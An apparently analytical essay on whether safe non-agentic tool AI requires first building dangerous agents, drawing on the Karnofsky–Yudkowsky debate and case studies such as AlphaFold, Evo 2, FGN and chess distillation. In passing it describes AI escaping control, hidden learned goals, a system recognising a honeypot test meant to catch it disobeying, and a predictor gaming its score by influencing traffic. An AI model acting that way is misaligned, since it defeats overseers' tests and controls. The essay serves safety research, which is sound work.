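# Whether building safe non-agentic AI tools requires first building hazardous agentic systems

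## What does the claim say, and who made it?

A tool AI computes and reports answers, predictions or plans and leaves every action to people, as a chatbot does when it explains how to book a flight. An agent chooses and carries out actions over many steps to bring about an outcome, as a program does when it opens the airline's site, compares fares and pays. Researchers who fear that very capable agents could escape human control have long discussed building tools instead, since a machine that only answers questions has fewer ways to do damage. One objection to this plan is that somebody may first have to build a dangerous agent to get a capable tool.

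If the claim is true, choosing tools over agents does not avoid the danger of agents. Developers would keep the agent in a laboratory instead of selling it, but someone could still steal a copy or let it loose by mistake. A law that banned the sale of agents but allowed tools would leave that hazard in place. If the claim is false, tools offer a real alternative to agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents are rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, and that incidents are increasing.

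### The route planner

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished AI tools from AI agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The Singularity Institute was a small charity that hoped to work out how to give a superhuman AI safe goals. Karnofsky complained that its staff assumed such an AI would be an agent, and he offered Google Maps as a counterexample.

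He described tools and agents as programs with two steps. The first step, which they share, is to calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. In the second step, a tool summarises the result for the user, including A's likely consequences and other actions that score well on P, while an agent executes A. For a route planner, D is the map and traffic reports, A is a route, and P could be negative travel time, so that the fastest route scores highest. The program is a tool if it displays the best route, and an agent if it controls a car's steering and pedals to follow that route.

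Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, pointed out in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a planner does not check every route. He would start from A* search, a standard method that scores each junction by the cost of reaching it plus an estimate of the remaining cost, f = g + h, and extends the most promising partial route first. A faster variant multiplies the estimate by a weight greater than one. It may miss the best route, but the cost of the route it returns is at most a known multiple of the lowest possible cost. So the planner optimises, in the sense that it searches among options for one that scores well, without acting on anything.

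Goal-directedness is a tendency to select outputs for the outcomes they bring about. A route planner that displays a route because it is the shortest on the map lacks this tendency, but one that displayed whatever route would bring the driver back to the app tomorrow would have it, and could sometimes score better by misleading the driver. Karnofsky held that Google Maps has no single parameter of this sort to maximise. The essayist Gwern was less sure, and suggested in a footnote to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the whole arrangement might count as a "secret agent", since Google doubtless tests versions of the product on its users to raise usage, and drivers who follow the directions change the traffic, which then feeds back into the data.

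Much of that disagreement depends on how developers choose between versions of a model. Under consequence-invariant training, they never reward or select a model for the effects its deployed outputs have on the world. A planner fitted to last year's recorded travel times meets this standard, but one that the company keeps because it brought in more visitors does not, even if the two look the same to users.

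Agentic capability is the ability to plan and carry out long tasks, whether or not the system has goals of its own. A route planner that can also book the ferry, move the driver's meetings and handle a closed road has more of it than one that only plots routes on a map, even if it acts only when instructed.

Under Karnofsky's definition, a program can run as a tool wherever its calculation is "separable (by the programmers) as a distinct step". He thought this condition held for nearly all modern software and, with less confidence, for intelligence in general. It is easy to check in a hand-written planner, where a programmer can delete the line that carries out the plan and keep the line that prints it. It is harder to check in a neural network, where training sets the numbers used in the calculation and nobody writes the steps. His definition also covers only how the finished program runs,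 so a system that reports and never acts would count as a tool even if it owed its abilities to an agent its developers used during development.

### Narrow, non-agentic and safe

Discussions of tool AI often conflate three properties. Narrow AI is competent in only one domain. It can be a tool, like a route planner, or an agent, like a self-driving car or a high-frequency trading program, which places orders within microseconds without anyone approving them. A language model that answers questions on law, chemistry and cooking is general, but if it isn't connected to other software, only its readers can act on its answers.

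An AI tool can be narrow and non-agentic and still be hazardous. A system is hazardous if it could cause serious harm when someone misuses or steals it, or when it pursues goals nobody intended. For example, a program that predicts how a change to a virus would alter the virus's behaviour is narrow and takes no action, but it could still help someone make a weapon. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert report of the same name, Fattahi (2026) reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential.

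Karnofsky accepted that a general tool could be worse. In 2011 he exchanged emails with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn about a "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as people in all areas). Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) pictured a program that would take any goal from its user, predict the outcome of each possible action and report the best one. Karnofsky agreed that this program would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to seize power than about the program itself.

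Tallinn also worried that anyone could wrap such a predictor in a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asked it for the best data to send across the internet to achieve some target, and that the combination would behave as an agent. Developers now call this kind of wrapper a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and can connect it to software or the internet. Tallinn also suspected that, in practice, the Google Maps AGI would either fall well below human level in something important, such as programming, or seem safe only because its designers had pictured it working in a narrow domain.

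A scaffolded agent is built from a tool that already exists. The objection about making tools is that the agent must come first. A person can therefore accept everything Tallinn wrote about master programs and still believe that nobody needs an agent to build the predictor.

### How the claim arose

The idea predates Karnofsky's terminology. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky responded to the proposal that an AI should just answer questions by arguing that such an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made this point about search in different terms.

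Tallinn gave a different reason in the 2011 emails. He thought superintelligence was more likely to come from a self-improving system because developers would find it easier to use early versions of a program to develop later ones. He compared this to how programmers use a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, to compile its own next version.

Karnofsky had three answers. First, trial and error can produce a superhuman chess player because a computer can simulate chess, but learning general intelligence that way would seem to require a perfect simulation of the world. Second, a program that rewrites its own code needs a measure of which changes are improvements, and anyone who could write down that measure for general intelligence would understand the subject well enough to build the tool directly. Third, people had found the right algorithms for most superhuman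 programs up to then, with computers helping.

Later developments have weakened that last answer. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first trained by predicting human players' moves, and Gwern notes that self-play then raised it from professional to superhuman strength. This counts against Karnofsky's remark about history, but it fits his remark about chess equally well, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. His demand for a measure of improvement has also been weakened, since developers of language models found one that needs no theory of intelligence, which is how well the model predicts text. That does little to support Tallinn, however, because a program can be scored on text prediction without taking any action in the world.

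Karnofsky returned to self-improvement in 2012, writing that a tool could go through an improvement process that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced a new tool, so self-improvement would not by itself imply an agent. He conceded to Tallinn that developers would use programs to help build better programs, but he doubted that a machine less able than people would ever run the whole process alone.

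Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the control of question-answering AI at Oxford, came closer to the claim in its present form. Most of *Tools versus agents* (2012) concerns the finished tool, which might summarise a terrible plan attractively or favour plans that nobody would want to stop until too late. Near the end, Armstrong considers whether anyone is likely to build such a tool, and remarks that a superintelligent AI may be impossible without "it needing goals at some point in its development process". The developers would then have to remove those goals. If they failed, the supposed tool would be an agent that used people to carry out whatever fragments of its goals remained. He does not explain why goals would be necessary or at what stage they would come in.

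Gwern's even shorter statement, one entry in a list of known problems with tool AI, is that developing one "might require another AI, which itself is dangerous". Gwern gives no argument for it. The two remarks also describe different situations. Armstrong describes a single system that starts out with goals, which its makers must remove. Gwern describes two systems, and the tool could have no goals even if the AI needed to develop it had them.

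### Four meanings of "requires"

Remarks this brief leave open how strong the claim is, and different evidence would refute it at different strengths.

Taken strictly, the claim means that no capable tool can exist unless somebody first builds a dangerous agent. A single capable tool with no such agent in its history would refute it. If "capable" only means better than people at one task, an early route planner is enough to refute it. Hardly anyone in the debate has held this strict version. Yudkowsky, while arguing against Karnofsky, allowed that people might build a smarter-than-human question-answerer from their own understanding of thought, without any self-improvement. He called this unlikely, "but not impossible".

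A more plausible, threshold version of the claim is that developers can build tools without dangerous agents only up to some level of capability. Armstrong's remark, which is about superintelligence, belongs to this version. A tool above that level, built without such an agent, would refute it, but a route planner is too weak to do so. This test works only if whoever makes the claim has said where the level lies and how to measure it; otherwise they can dismiss every counterexample as too weak. Until such a tool exists, the evidence has to come from trends. The threshold version loses support if agent-free methods keep improving as developers add data and computing power, and gains support if those methods stall at a point where agents keep improving.

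Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so possible agents can do everything a tool can. He concedes that this does not prove tools are worse. The proof also gives no reason to expect a limit on what people can build without agents.

"Requires" may also be meant loosely, to say that safe tools can be built without agents but that doing so takes more time or resources. Most of Gwern's essay supports a claim of this strength. In active learning, for instance, a program picks the examples it will learn most from instead of taking them at random. On a toy problem, this reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, ignoring constants, the program needs about ten examples instead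 of about a thousand. To refute this version of the claim, someone would have to bring two systems to the same performance, one developed with agents and one without, and show that the agent-free one took no more data, computing, labour or time.

Savings of this kind support the claim only if they come from hazardous agents. Gwern defines an action very broadly, so that it includes a network's choice of which part of a picture to process more closely. A program that selects its own training photographs is an agent only in this loose sense, and it is harmless. The same condition applies to stronger and weaker versions of the claim, because an agent that is necessary but harmless would leave the case for tools intact.

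The weakest version of the claim is that developers could build tools without dangerous agents, perhaps with tolerable drawbacks, but won't because of competition. Gwern makes an economic argument of this kind, starting from Amdahl's law, which describes how much a multi-step process can be sped up. If human review takes up a share s of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/s times faster. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed, however good its software becomes, while a rival without staff in the loop has no such limit. The argument is about using agents, but it also applies to building with them wherever human researchers are the slow step. Tallinn foresaw similar pressure on groups with rival systems to cut the time their machines spend waiting for people.

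Developers' conduct could refute this version of the claim, but a technical demonstration could not. For example, leading developers might keep to agent-free methods for years while faster ones were available, or a law or agreement might hold them to it. Karnofsky answered the argument from racing by saying that a programmer who releases an agent to get ahead of rivals is ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy is security measures to stop such people. This is a fair reply to anyone who mistakes competition for a technical fact about tools, but it offers little reassurance, because it depends on somebody being able to enforce the measures.

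### Where an agent could enter

An agent could come into the making of a tool at four places, and the route planner can illustrate all of them.

The hazardous system could form inside the model. Even if a company trains its planner as a predictor, which learns to estimate what is true or what comes next and is not rewarded for results, training might produce a learned optimiser. This is a search process within the network, possibly with an objective its designers did not choose. Armstrong's unscrubbed goals would belong to this case, and Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments about search apply to it. Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, tries to prevent anything like this from arising.

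The tool could be trained by distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher would be an agent trained by reinforcement learning: it tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The company might let such an agent drive millions of trips and then train the planner on the routes it took. The planner may only print directions, but the company would have built the driving agent first, and someone would still have a copy of it.

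The agent could instead be the engineer that writes the planner's code, designs the network and runs the experiments. Tallinn's early versions that help to develop later ones fit this description, and Gwern's "another AI" is most naturally read the same way. One reply is Karnofsky's improvement process with a fixed number of rounds, and another is Eric Drexler's proposal to divide such work among many bounded AI services.

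People most easily overlook the testing stage, because the tool has already been built by then. Developers who want to know what a model could do in the wrong hands practise elicitation, which means using prompting, added tools or further training to bring out the most it can do. For the planner, that might mean putting it in a scaffold, connecting it to a car and seeing how far it gets. Armstrong discussed a related test in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Developers would leave tempting resources within reach of a question-answering system, instruct it not to access them, and watch whether it disobeyed. He thought this test was important early in development, when the aim is to detect betrayal, but nearly useless once the system is superintelligent and can recognise the trap. Elicitation has a different problem, which is that testers who add the scaffold and further training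 may turn a harmless planner into the project's first dangerous agent.

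## Have powerful tools been built without agents?

AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good candidate to refute the strict version of the claim. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which biologists need to know to understand what the protein does in a cell. Working out one shape in the laboratory takes months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote that around 100,000 proteins had a known structure, compared with billions that had a known sequence.

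### How DeepMind built AlphaFold 2

DeepMind trained the network on structures released up to the end of April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have determined. For each protein, the network receives the sequence of amino acids, a set of related sequences from other organisms and, where they exist, the structures of a few related proteins. The related sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. The network outputs a position for every atom except the hydrogens.

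During training, a loss function measures how wrong each output is, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the loss. AlphaFold's main loss compares the predicted structure with the laboratory's structure from many viewpoints. Each amino acid k has a position tₖ and an orientation Rₖ. The program lines up the two structures so that they agree on amino acid k, and then measures how far each atom i lies from where it should be:

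d = ‖Rₖ⁻¹(xᵢ − tₖ) − R′ₖ⁻¹(x′ᵢ − t′ₖ)‖

Here xᵢ is the predicted position of the atom, and the primes mark the laboratory's values. The loss averages these distances over all amino acids and atoms, capping each distance so that a few badly misplaced atoms cannot dominate the average. Smaller additional losses train the network to fill in hidden parts of the related sequences and to estimate its own accuracy at each amino acid. None of these losses depends on what anyone later does with a predicted structure, so training does not reward the network for affecting the world.

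The team then used distillation, with an earlier version of the network as the teacher. The earlier version predicted structures for 355,993 sequences that had no laboratory structure, and the team kept its most confident predictions. They trained a fresh network of the same design from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank. To stop the new network from simply copying the old one, they cropped the proteins and withheld some of the related sequences. This improved accuracy considerably, although laboratory data alone had been enough for high accuracy. The teacher in distillation therefore need not be an agent, since here it was a predictor and the student still outperformed it.

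All this took modest resources by today's standards. The main training stage ran for about a week on 128 cores of Google's machine-learning chips, and fine-tuning took about four more days. The paper has 34 authors.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a competition held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

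One finding complicates the picture of the network as a simple predictor. Jumper and colleagues examined the structure represented in the network after each of its 48 processing blocks. For some proteins, it reached the right shape within the first few blocks. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged pieces of the structure through nearly its full depth before settling. The network was trained only to match fixed laboratory structures, but this process looks like search, and someone might call the network a learned optimiser. There is no sign that it searches over anything except protein shapes.

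### Genomes and weather

AlphaFold 2 is several years old, but DeepMind's newer AlphaGenome largely uses the same methods. More than 98% of the genetic variation observed in people lies outside the DNA that codes for proteins, where its effects are hard to predict. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reads a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 sets of human laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a given type of cell. To estimate what a mutation does, a researcher runs the network on the sequence with and without the mutation and compares the results.

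AlphaGenome was also trained in two stages. The team first trained a group of networks on experimental measurements, then trained a single network to reproduce the group's predictions on altered DNA sequences. This final network matched or beat the best outside model in 25 of 26 tests of mutation effects. In one test, on mutations known to change a gene's activity, the cut-off was set so that 90% of its predictions of whether activity would rise or fall were correct. At that accuracy, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the mutations, compared with 19% for Borzoi, an earlier model.

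Evo 2, a model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, can generate DNA sequences as well as analyze them. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that it learned to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, much as a language model learns to predict text. Mutations that make a sequence much less likely, by the model's estimate, are often harmful. The developers estimate that training the largest version took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly two-thirds of their figure for DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose language model. Training without agents has therefore extended to large systems.

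The developers also put Evo 2 inside a scaffold to design DNA that would be open to the cell's machinery in some places and closed in others. Evo 2 proposed many 128-letter continuations of a sequence, and two other predictors estimated how open each would be. An ordinary search program kept the best candidates, extended them and repeated the process. This combination selects sequences for a predicted effect in a cell, so it is closer to goal-directedness than anything in AlphaFold. It still fits Karnofsky's definition of a tool, because the program's output was a sequence and people decided whether to make it. When collaborators put some of the designs into mouse stem cells, the measured pattern closely matched the predicted one, according to the Arc Institute's 2026 progress report, *Evo 2*.

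Weather forecasting has gone the same way. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe FGN, a DeepMind model that forecasts the global weather up to 15 days ahead in steps of six hours. It learned from reconstructions of past weather, which combine observations with a physics simulation. Because forecasters need a range of possible outcomes, its loss rewards honest uncertainty. In training, the model makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of a quantity whose recorded value is y, and the loss is

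½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

If the temperature was 20°C, two forecasts of 18°C score 2, while forecasts of 18°C and 21°C score 0, and lower scores are better. Over many cases, the model scores best when the spread of its forecasts matches the real spread of outcomes. It cannot improve its score by influencing people, because the weather it is scored against has already been recorded.

Late in training, FGN makes up to eight forecasts in a row, each from its own previous outputs, and the loss covers all of them. Training therefore adjusts an early output partly for its effect on later ones, which faintly resembles planning. However, an early output affects only the rest of the forecast, and every step is compared with recorded weather. Alet and colleagues found this stage helpful but not essential. They chose the design using 2022 as a trial year, then tested the model on 2023. It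 outperformed both DeepMind's previous model and the ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a physics simulation many times.

### Looking for the agent

The table shows whether an agent was involved in each of these four tools at each of the four places where one could have entered. "Not documented" means that the published account of the tool is not enough to tell.

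| Tool | Agent inside? | Agent as teacher? | Agent as engineer? | Agent as tester? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | No sign of one | No: laboratory structures and an earlier predictor | No: too early for capable AI engineers | No: blind comparison with laboratory structures |
| AlphaGenome | No sign of one | No: laboratory measurements and earlier predictors | Not documented | No: unseen DNA and laboratory results |
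| Evo 2 | No sign in the network; its design scaffold searches for a chosen effect | No: natural DNA | Not documented | No for its predictions; not documented for misuse tests |
| FGN | No sign of one | No: past weather, reconstructed with physics models | Not documented | No: recorded weather |

The answers about whether these networks contain an agent are the least certain, because they rest mostly on how the networks learned. Evo 2's developers examined its internal workings and found features that correspond to known biology, such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene. They were not looking for goals, so the absence of any sign of them is reassuring mainly because nothing in the training would have favoured goals about the outside world.

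The engineering column is weak for a different reason. Researchers who ask an AI assistant to write some code may not think to report it, and AI now does much of the programming at some laboratories. The Arc Institute also lists among its projects AI agents that find and clean single-cell data for training models. Those agents prepare data for a different family of models from Evo 2, and nothing suggests they are hazardous, but they show how easily an agent could become involved in building a biological tool.

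AlphaFold 2 therefore refutes the strict claim most clearly, because no AI agent in 2020 could have done the research engineering it needed. DeepMind had built game-playing agents before, but AlphaFold didn't learn from them, and a program that plays Go isn't hazardous anyway. The three newer tools refute the claim that a capable tool must contain an agent or learn from one, but until someone documents who did their engineering, they can't refute the claim that an agent must do it.

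The threshold version is harder to assess. All four tools do something that no person could do by hand, so they refute any version that sets the threshold at superhuman skill in one task. They provide no evidence about a threshold at general scientific ability or superintelligence, because none of them comes near either. Agent-free methods have kept improving in protein structure, genomics and weather. Google reports that its latest weather model's rainfall forecasts are 60% better than its predecessor's, according to RTTNews' *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026).

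None of the four projects compared its tool with an equally good one built with more help from agents, so they don't show whether avoiding agents takes extra resources. They do weaken the argument from competition a little. AlphaFold 2 won an open contest as a predictor, and weather services are adopting predictors because they need little computing. One of the machine-learned models that the US weather agency NOAA now runs uses 0.3% of the computing its physics-based counterpart needs for a forecast, as Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. Competition favoured tools in these cases only because tools were the best way to win, so the cases are weak evidence of what developers will do in fields where an agent would beat a tool.

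### Data, targets and boundaries

The successes share features that limit how far anyone can generalise from them. All four tools had plentiful data that people had already gathered by measurement. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) traces AlphaFold's achievement to decades of work on experimental structures and to earlier statistical methods. Daryl Kleist, a deputy director at NOAA's modelling centre, credits much of the new weather models' skill to training data that came mainly from older physics-based systems.

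In one sense, then, these tools did need human agents, the crystallographers, geneticists and meteorologists who chose what to measure over several decades. Where no archive of such measurements exists, somebody has to create one, and a developer might be tempted to give that job to an AI that plans and runs experiments. Sometimes a less processed archive than the one used so far is enough. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that still needs observations but forecasts directly from them, without first combining them with a physics model's estimate of the atmosphere.

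AlphaFold and AlphaGenome perform worse where data are scarce. AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to work from, and AlphaGenome underestimates the influence of DNA that is very far from the gene it controls.

A computer could also check each tool's predictions automatically, by measuring how far a predicted atom was from its true position or a predicted temperature from the recorded one. The less a task allows this, the more checking people have to do. The Arc Institute used Evo 2, after further training on related genomes, to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody could tell from the loss which designs would work, so the researchers made 285 of them and found that 16 did. That is an impressive result for a whole genome, even one with only 11 genes, but making and testing viruses is a much slower way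 to learn than comparing millions of predictions with an archive.

Finally, each tool works within a fixed domain. AlphaFold takes a protein sequence and returns coordinates, and it cannot decide that a different protein would be more worth studying. Curing a cancer is a broader problem, involving biology, chemistry, manufacturing and the behaviour of patients and doctors. There is also no large dataset of cures to learn from, and it can take years to find out whether a treatment worked.

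### MIRI's argument about medicine

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, thinks this difference matters a great deal. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes a hypothetical single international project that uses AI for humanity's benefit and stops at the first warning sign, with all other frontier AI development banned. MIRI would rather shut such a project down, because it thinks most ways of running one would kill everyone if the project succeeded in building biomedical AI at or above human level.

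MIRI's argument is a version of the threshold claim. It starts from the premise that some medical problems benefit from general intelligence. MIRI argues that if training keeps making a system better at medicine, it will eventually make the system better at reasoning in general, because "the facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world." A system with enough of this ability could infer that people exist, work out programming and game theory for itself, and end up with goals of its own. On this view, training a tool could produce a dangerous agent even if its developers never wanted one.

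MIRI accepts that a system can be too weak and narrow to be dangerous, and thinks the 2020 language model GPT-3 was one such system. It also outlines how a project might get further. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate the facts into a special-purpose language, leaving out everything about authors, programming and the wider world. The developers would then train a new AI on those facts alone. MIRI thinks this AI might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before the first warning sign appeared. It calls the plan extremely dangerous but stops short of calling it impossible, and says it would trust very few people to run it.

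The four tools fit the concession well because their training data were already close to what MIRI's translator would produce. Atomic coordinates, DNA letters and air pressures contain no psychology, programming or game theory, so developers excluded those subjects without extra work by training on measurements instead of papers. But the tools cannot refute the main argument, because they are far below the level of capability MIRI fears.

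Evo 2 provides some evidence both for and against the idea that narrow training leads to broader abilities. According to the Arc Institute, outside researchers found that the model can learn a new pattern from examples in its prompt, an ability that many had attributed to something special about human language. It did this better than language models of similar size. The result supports MIRI's suspicion that general skills can emerge from narrow data. However, a model that can complete an unfamiliar pattern is still far from deducing that someone might switch it off, and no sign of that has been reported in Evo 2, even though it used about as much computing as a capable language model.

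MIRI does not say how capable a medical AI could become before problems began, but it does name a kind of evidence, the warning signs it says language models such as Claude 3 Opus already showed in 2024. If medical models kept improving for years without such signs, its pessimism would look less justified. The case for narrow tools would be much weaker if the signs appeared in a model trained only on molecules.

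Others doubt that anyone needs to approach the threshold. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for the Future Fund's A.I. Worldview Prize, predicts that a thousand separate narrow networks would beat one general system given the same data and computing power. It argues that a general system would take longer to train and check, and would run slowly because every question has to pass through an enormous network. It also claims that a narrow network cannot take over because its weights are frozen after training, so it cannot record which steps of a plan it has completed.

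Freezing a network's weights is not a general safeguard, because a scaffold can store a record of completed steps and feed it back to the network each time. The four cases also only partly support the bet on specialists. AlphaGenome, which predicts many kinds of measurement at once, beat several models that specialise in one kind, though a specialist model called Pangolin did better on one test of how cells edit genetic messages. Breadth within biology seems to help, but this doesn't show that a biology model would gain from learning to negotiate or write software. These objections don't refute the essay's broader claim that narrow systems can do most of what people want.

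The remaining disagreement is over who combines the tools' results. A cancer researcher can already use one tool to interpret a mutation and another to predict the shape of the protein it affects, and then decide which experiment to run. The researcher supplies the general intelligence, so the tools can stay narrow. This arrangement could deliver a large share of the benefits if most of the delay in medicine comes from problems that specialised predictors can solve. But if the delay comes mostly from choosing hypotheses and planning experiments, narrow tools will help less, and the temptation to automate the researcher will grow. None of the four projects measured how medical research time divides between these two kinds of work.

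### Hazards without agents

A biological tool can be dangerous without being an agent, because a person can supply the goal and do the laboratory work. Evo 2's developers did not want to release a model that could help someone manipulate or design viruses dangerous to humans, so they excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people.

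The developers then tested whether the omission had worked. The model predicted the genomes of such viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with how well proteins from human viruses functioned in experiments. When testers tried to make it produce dangerous viral proteins, the results were effectively random. These tests are good evidence about the model as released but weaker evidence about versions that others might modify, and Brixi and colleagues caution that further training for a specific task might get around the safeguard.

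That caution is important because the weights are published, and the developers cannot supervise how people use their copies. The Arc Institute counts more than 100,000 downloads across the Evo 2 models. A DNA model has also helped the institute design working viruses, though these were bacteriophages, which are harmless to human cells. Even a developer who used no agents at any stage of building a tool would have to decide what the tool should not learn.

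## Must a tool learn from an agent?

AlphaFold 2 and the weather models learned from data that people had already collected. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system limited to such data will learn less efficiently than one that chooses what to look at next, and that the gap probably grows as tasks get harder. If so, a tool might learn best from an agent, and anyone who wanted the tool would have a reason to build the agent first.

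### Choosing the data

The simplest case is a program that has to find a threshold, such as the kiln setting above which pots crack. The kiln's dial runs from 0 to 1, and the program has to find the unknown threshold θ to within 0.001. Each firing shows whether a pot cracks at one setting.

If the settings arrive at random, then after n firings the nearest tested setting on each side of θ is about 1/n away on average, so the program needs on the order of 1,000 firings. If the program can choose the settings, it can use binary search, which starts at 0.5, rules out the half of the dial that cannot contain θ, and repeats from the middle of what remains. Each firing halves the interval, so ten firings narrow it to 1/1,024. For an accuracy of one in a million, the program needs about a million random firings or 20 chosen ones.

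Gwern takes his general rates for active learning from a 2010 survey by Settles. For more complicated rules, the survey gives d/ε and d log(1/ε), where d grows with the complexity of the rule. Active learning usually saves less on real problems. For instance, if one firing in five gives a misleading result, the program has to repeat firings before it can safely rule out half the dial.

Gwern expects that choosing its own data will help a system on harder problems too, because most data add very little to what it knows. A classifier trained on 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat gains almost nothing from another dog. When success takes a long chain of steps, random data may contain no successes. A file of random robot-arm movements, for example, would probably include no successful grips, so a system that only studied the file would have nothing to imitate. A robot that tries its best sequence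 so far, varies it and keeps the improvements can learn to grip.

Binary search chooses actions over several steps to bring about an outcome, so it technically meets the definition of an agent, but it is harmless, as is a program that selects its own training photographs. Binary search can only query for results. Its queries don't change θ, the value it is searching for, and it can score better only by choosing good queries.

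Active learning becomes more hazardous as its queries affect more of the world. A route planner that picks which stored journeys to study is as harmless as binary search. One that sends drivers down an unfamiliar road to find out how long it takes is running a mild experiment on people. If the company also let it control the traffic lights and rewarded it for accurate predictions, it could raise its score by making traffic more predictable instead of by learning more. Gwern lists this among the known problems with question-answering AI. Most of the efficiency gains from active learning don't require giving a system that much influence.

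A person can also choose the experiments. A program can rank the options by how much information each is likely to provide, and a scientist can decide which to run, though this takes longer. Once somebody has collected the ten kiln settings and their results, a second program could work out θ from that fixed dataset without choosing any experiments. A tool that can't find good data itself can therefore benefit from an agent's skill at finding it, which is why a developer might want an agent to teach the tool.

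### Go and chess

AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games, then became superhuman through self-play. It played against itself, and training adjusted it towards moves that won, which led it to positions that had never appeared in the human games. DeepMind's later AlphaZero learned entirely from self-play.

Gwern uses Go to explain the limits of imitation. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones across the board, and a competent player on the losing side abandons it early. Human game records therefore contain few examples of how to answer someone who plays a hopeless ladder to the end, and networks trained only on those records can respond badly.

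Such mistakes also accumulate, according to a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that Gwern cites. Suppose an imitator has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering a situation its examples never covered, and makes a mistake at every step after that. Over 100 steps it makes about 5 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if it could recover at once. Without recovery, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of mistakes. A tool avoids much of this problem if its answers don't determine its next question. For example, a route planner's mistake on one driver's journey doesn't carry over to the next driver's.

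AlphaGo after self-play was an agent, since it chose moves over a whole game to win. But it acted only on a simulated board, where nothing it could do would hurt anyone. Chess is an even clearer case because the teacher did not have to learn by trial and error.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a predictor on the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess engine that works by search. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Stockfish combines alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, with a scoring function that people wrote by hand and recently supplemented with a neural network.

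The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, they gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. A network with 270 million parameters then learned to predict which of 128 equal bands of win probability each estimate fell into. To play, the network scores each legal move and the program picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without explicitly searching through possible replies.

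Against people in fast games on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Memory cannot explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, with these results:

| Program | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
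| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Largest network trained on Stockfish | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. A value network estimates who is winning. The comparison is rough because the programs differ in their training and in how much of a game's history they receive. Still, the student was clearly weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. With a gap of about 400 rating points, its expected score would be about 9 points in 100 games between them.

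A searchless chess tool can also come from self-play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that reaches grandmaster level without search. But developers don't need self-play to get a strong teacher. In the April 2026 ratings that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes, Stockfish is rated 3652 and Leela 3444.

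Stockfish is a planner that nobody would call hazardous, and a very capable tool learned from its plans. It models only chess and cannot affect anything off the board. This example shows that a planner need not be dangerous to be worth learning from. It does not show whether a tool could learn business strategy or medical research from a harmless planner, since in those fields no program has exact rules to search through and a good plan has to take account of people.

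### Distilling a reasoning model

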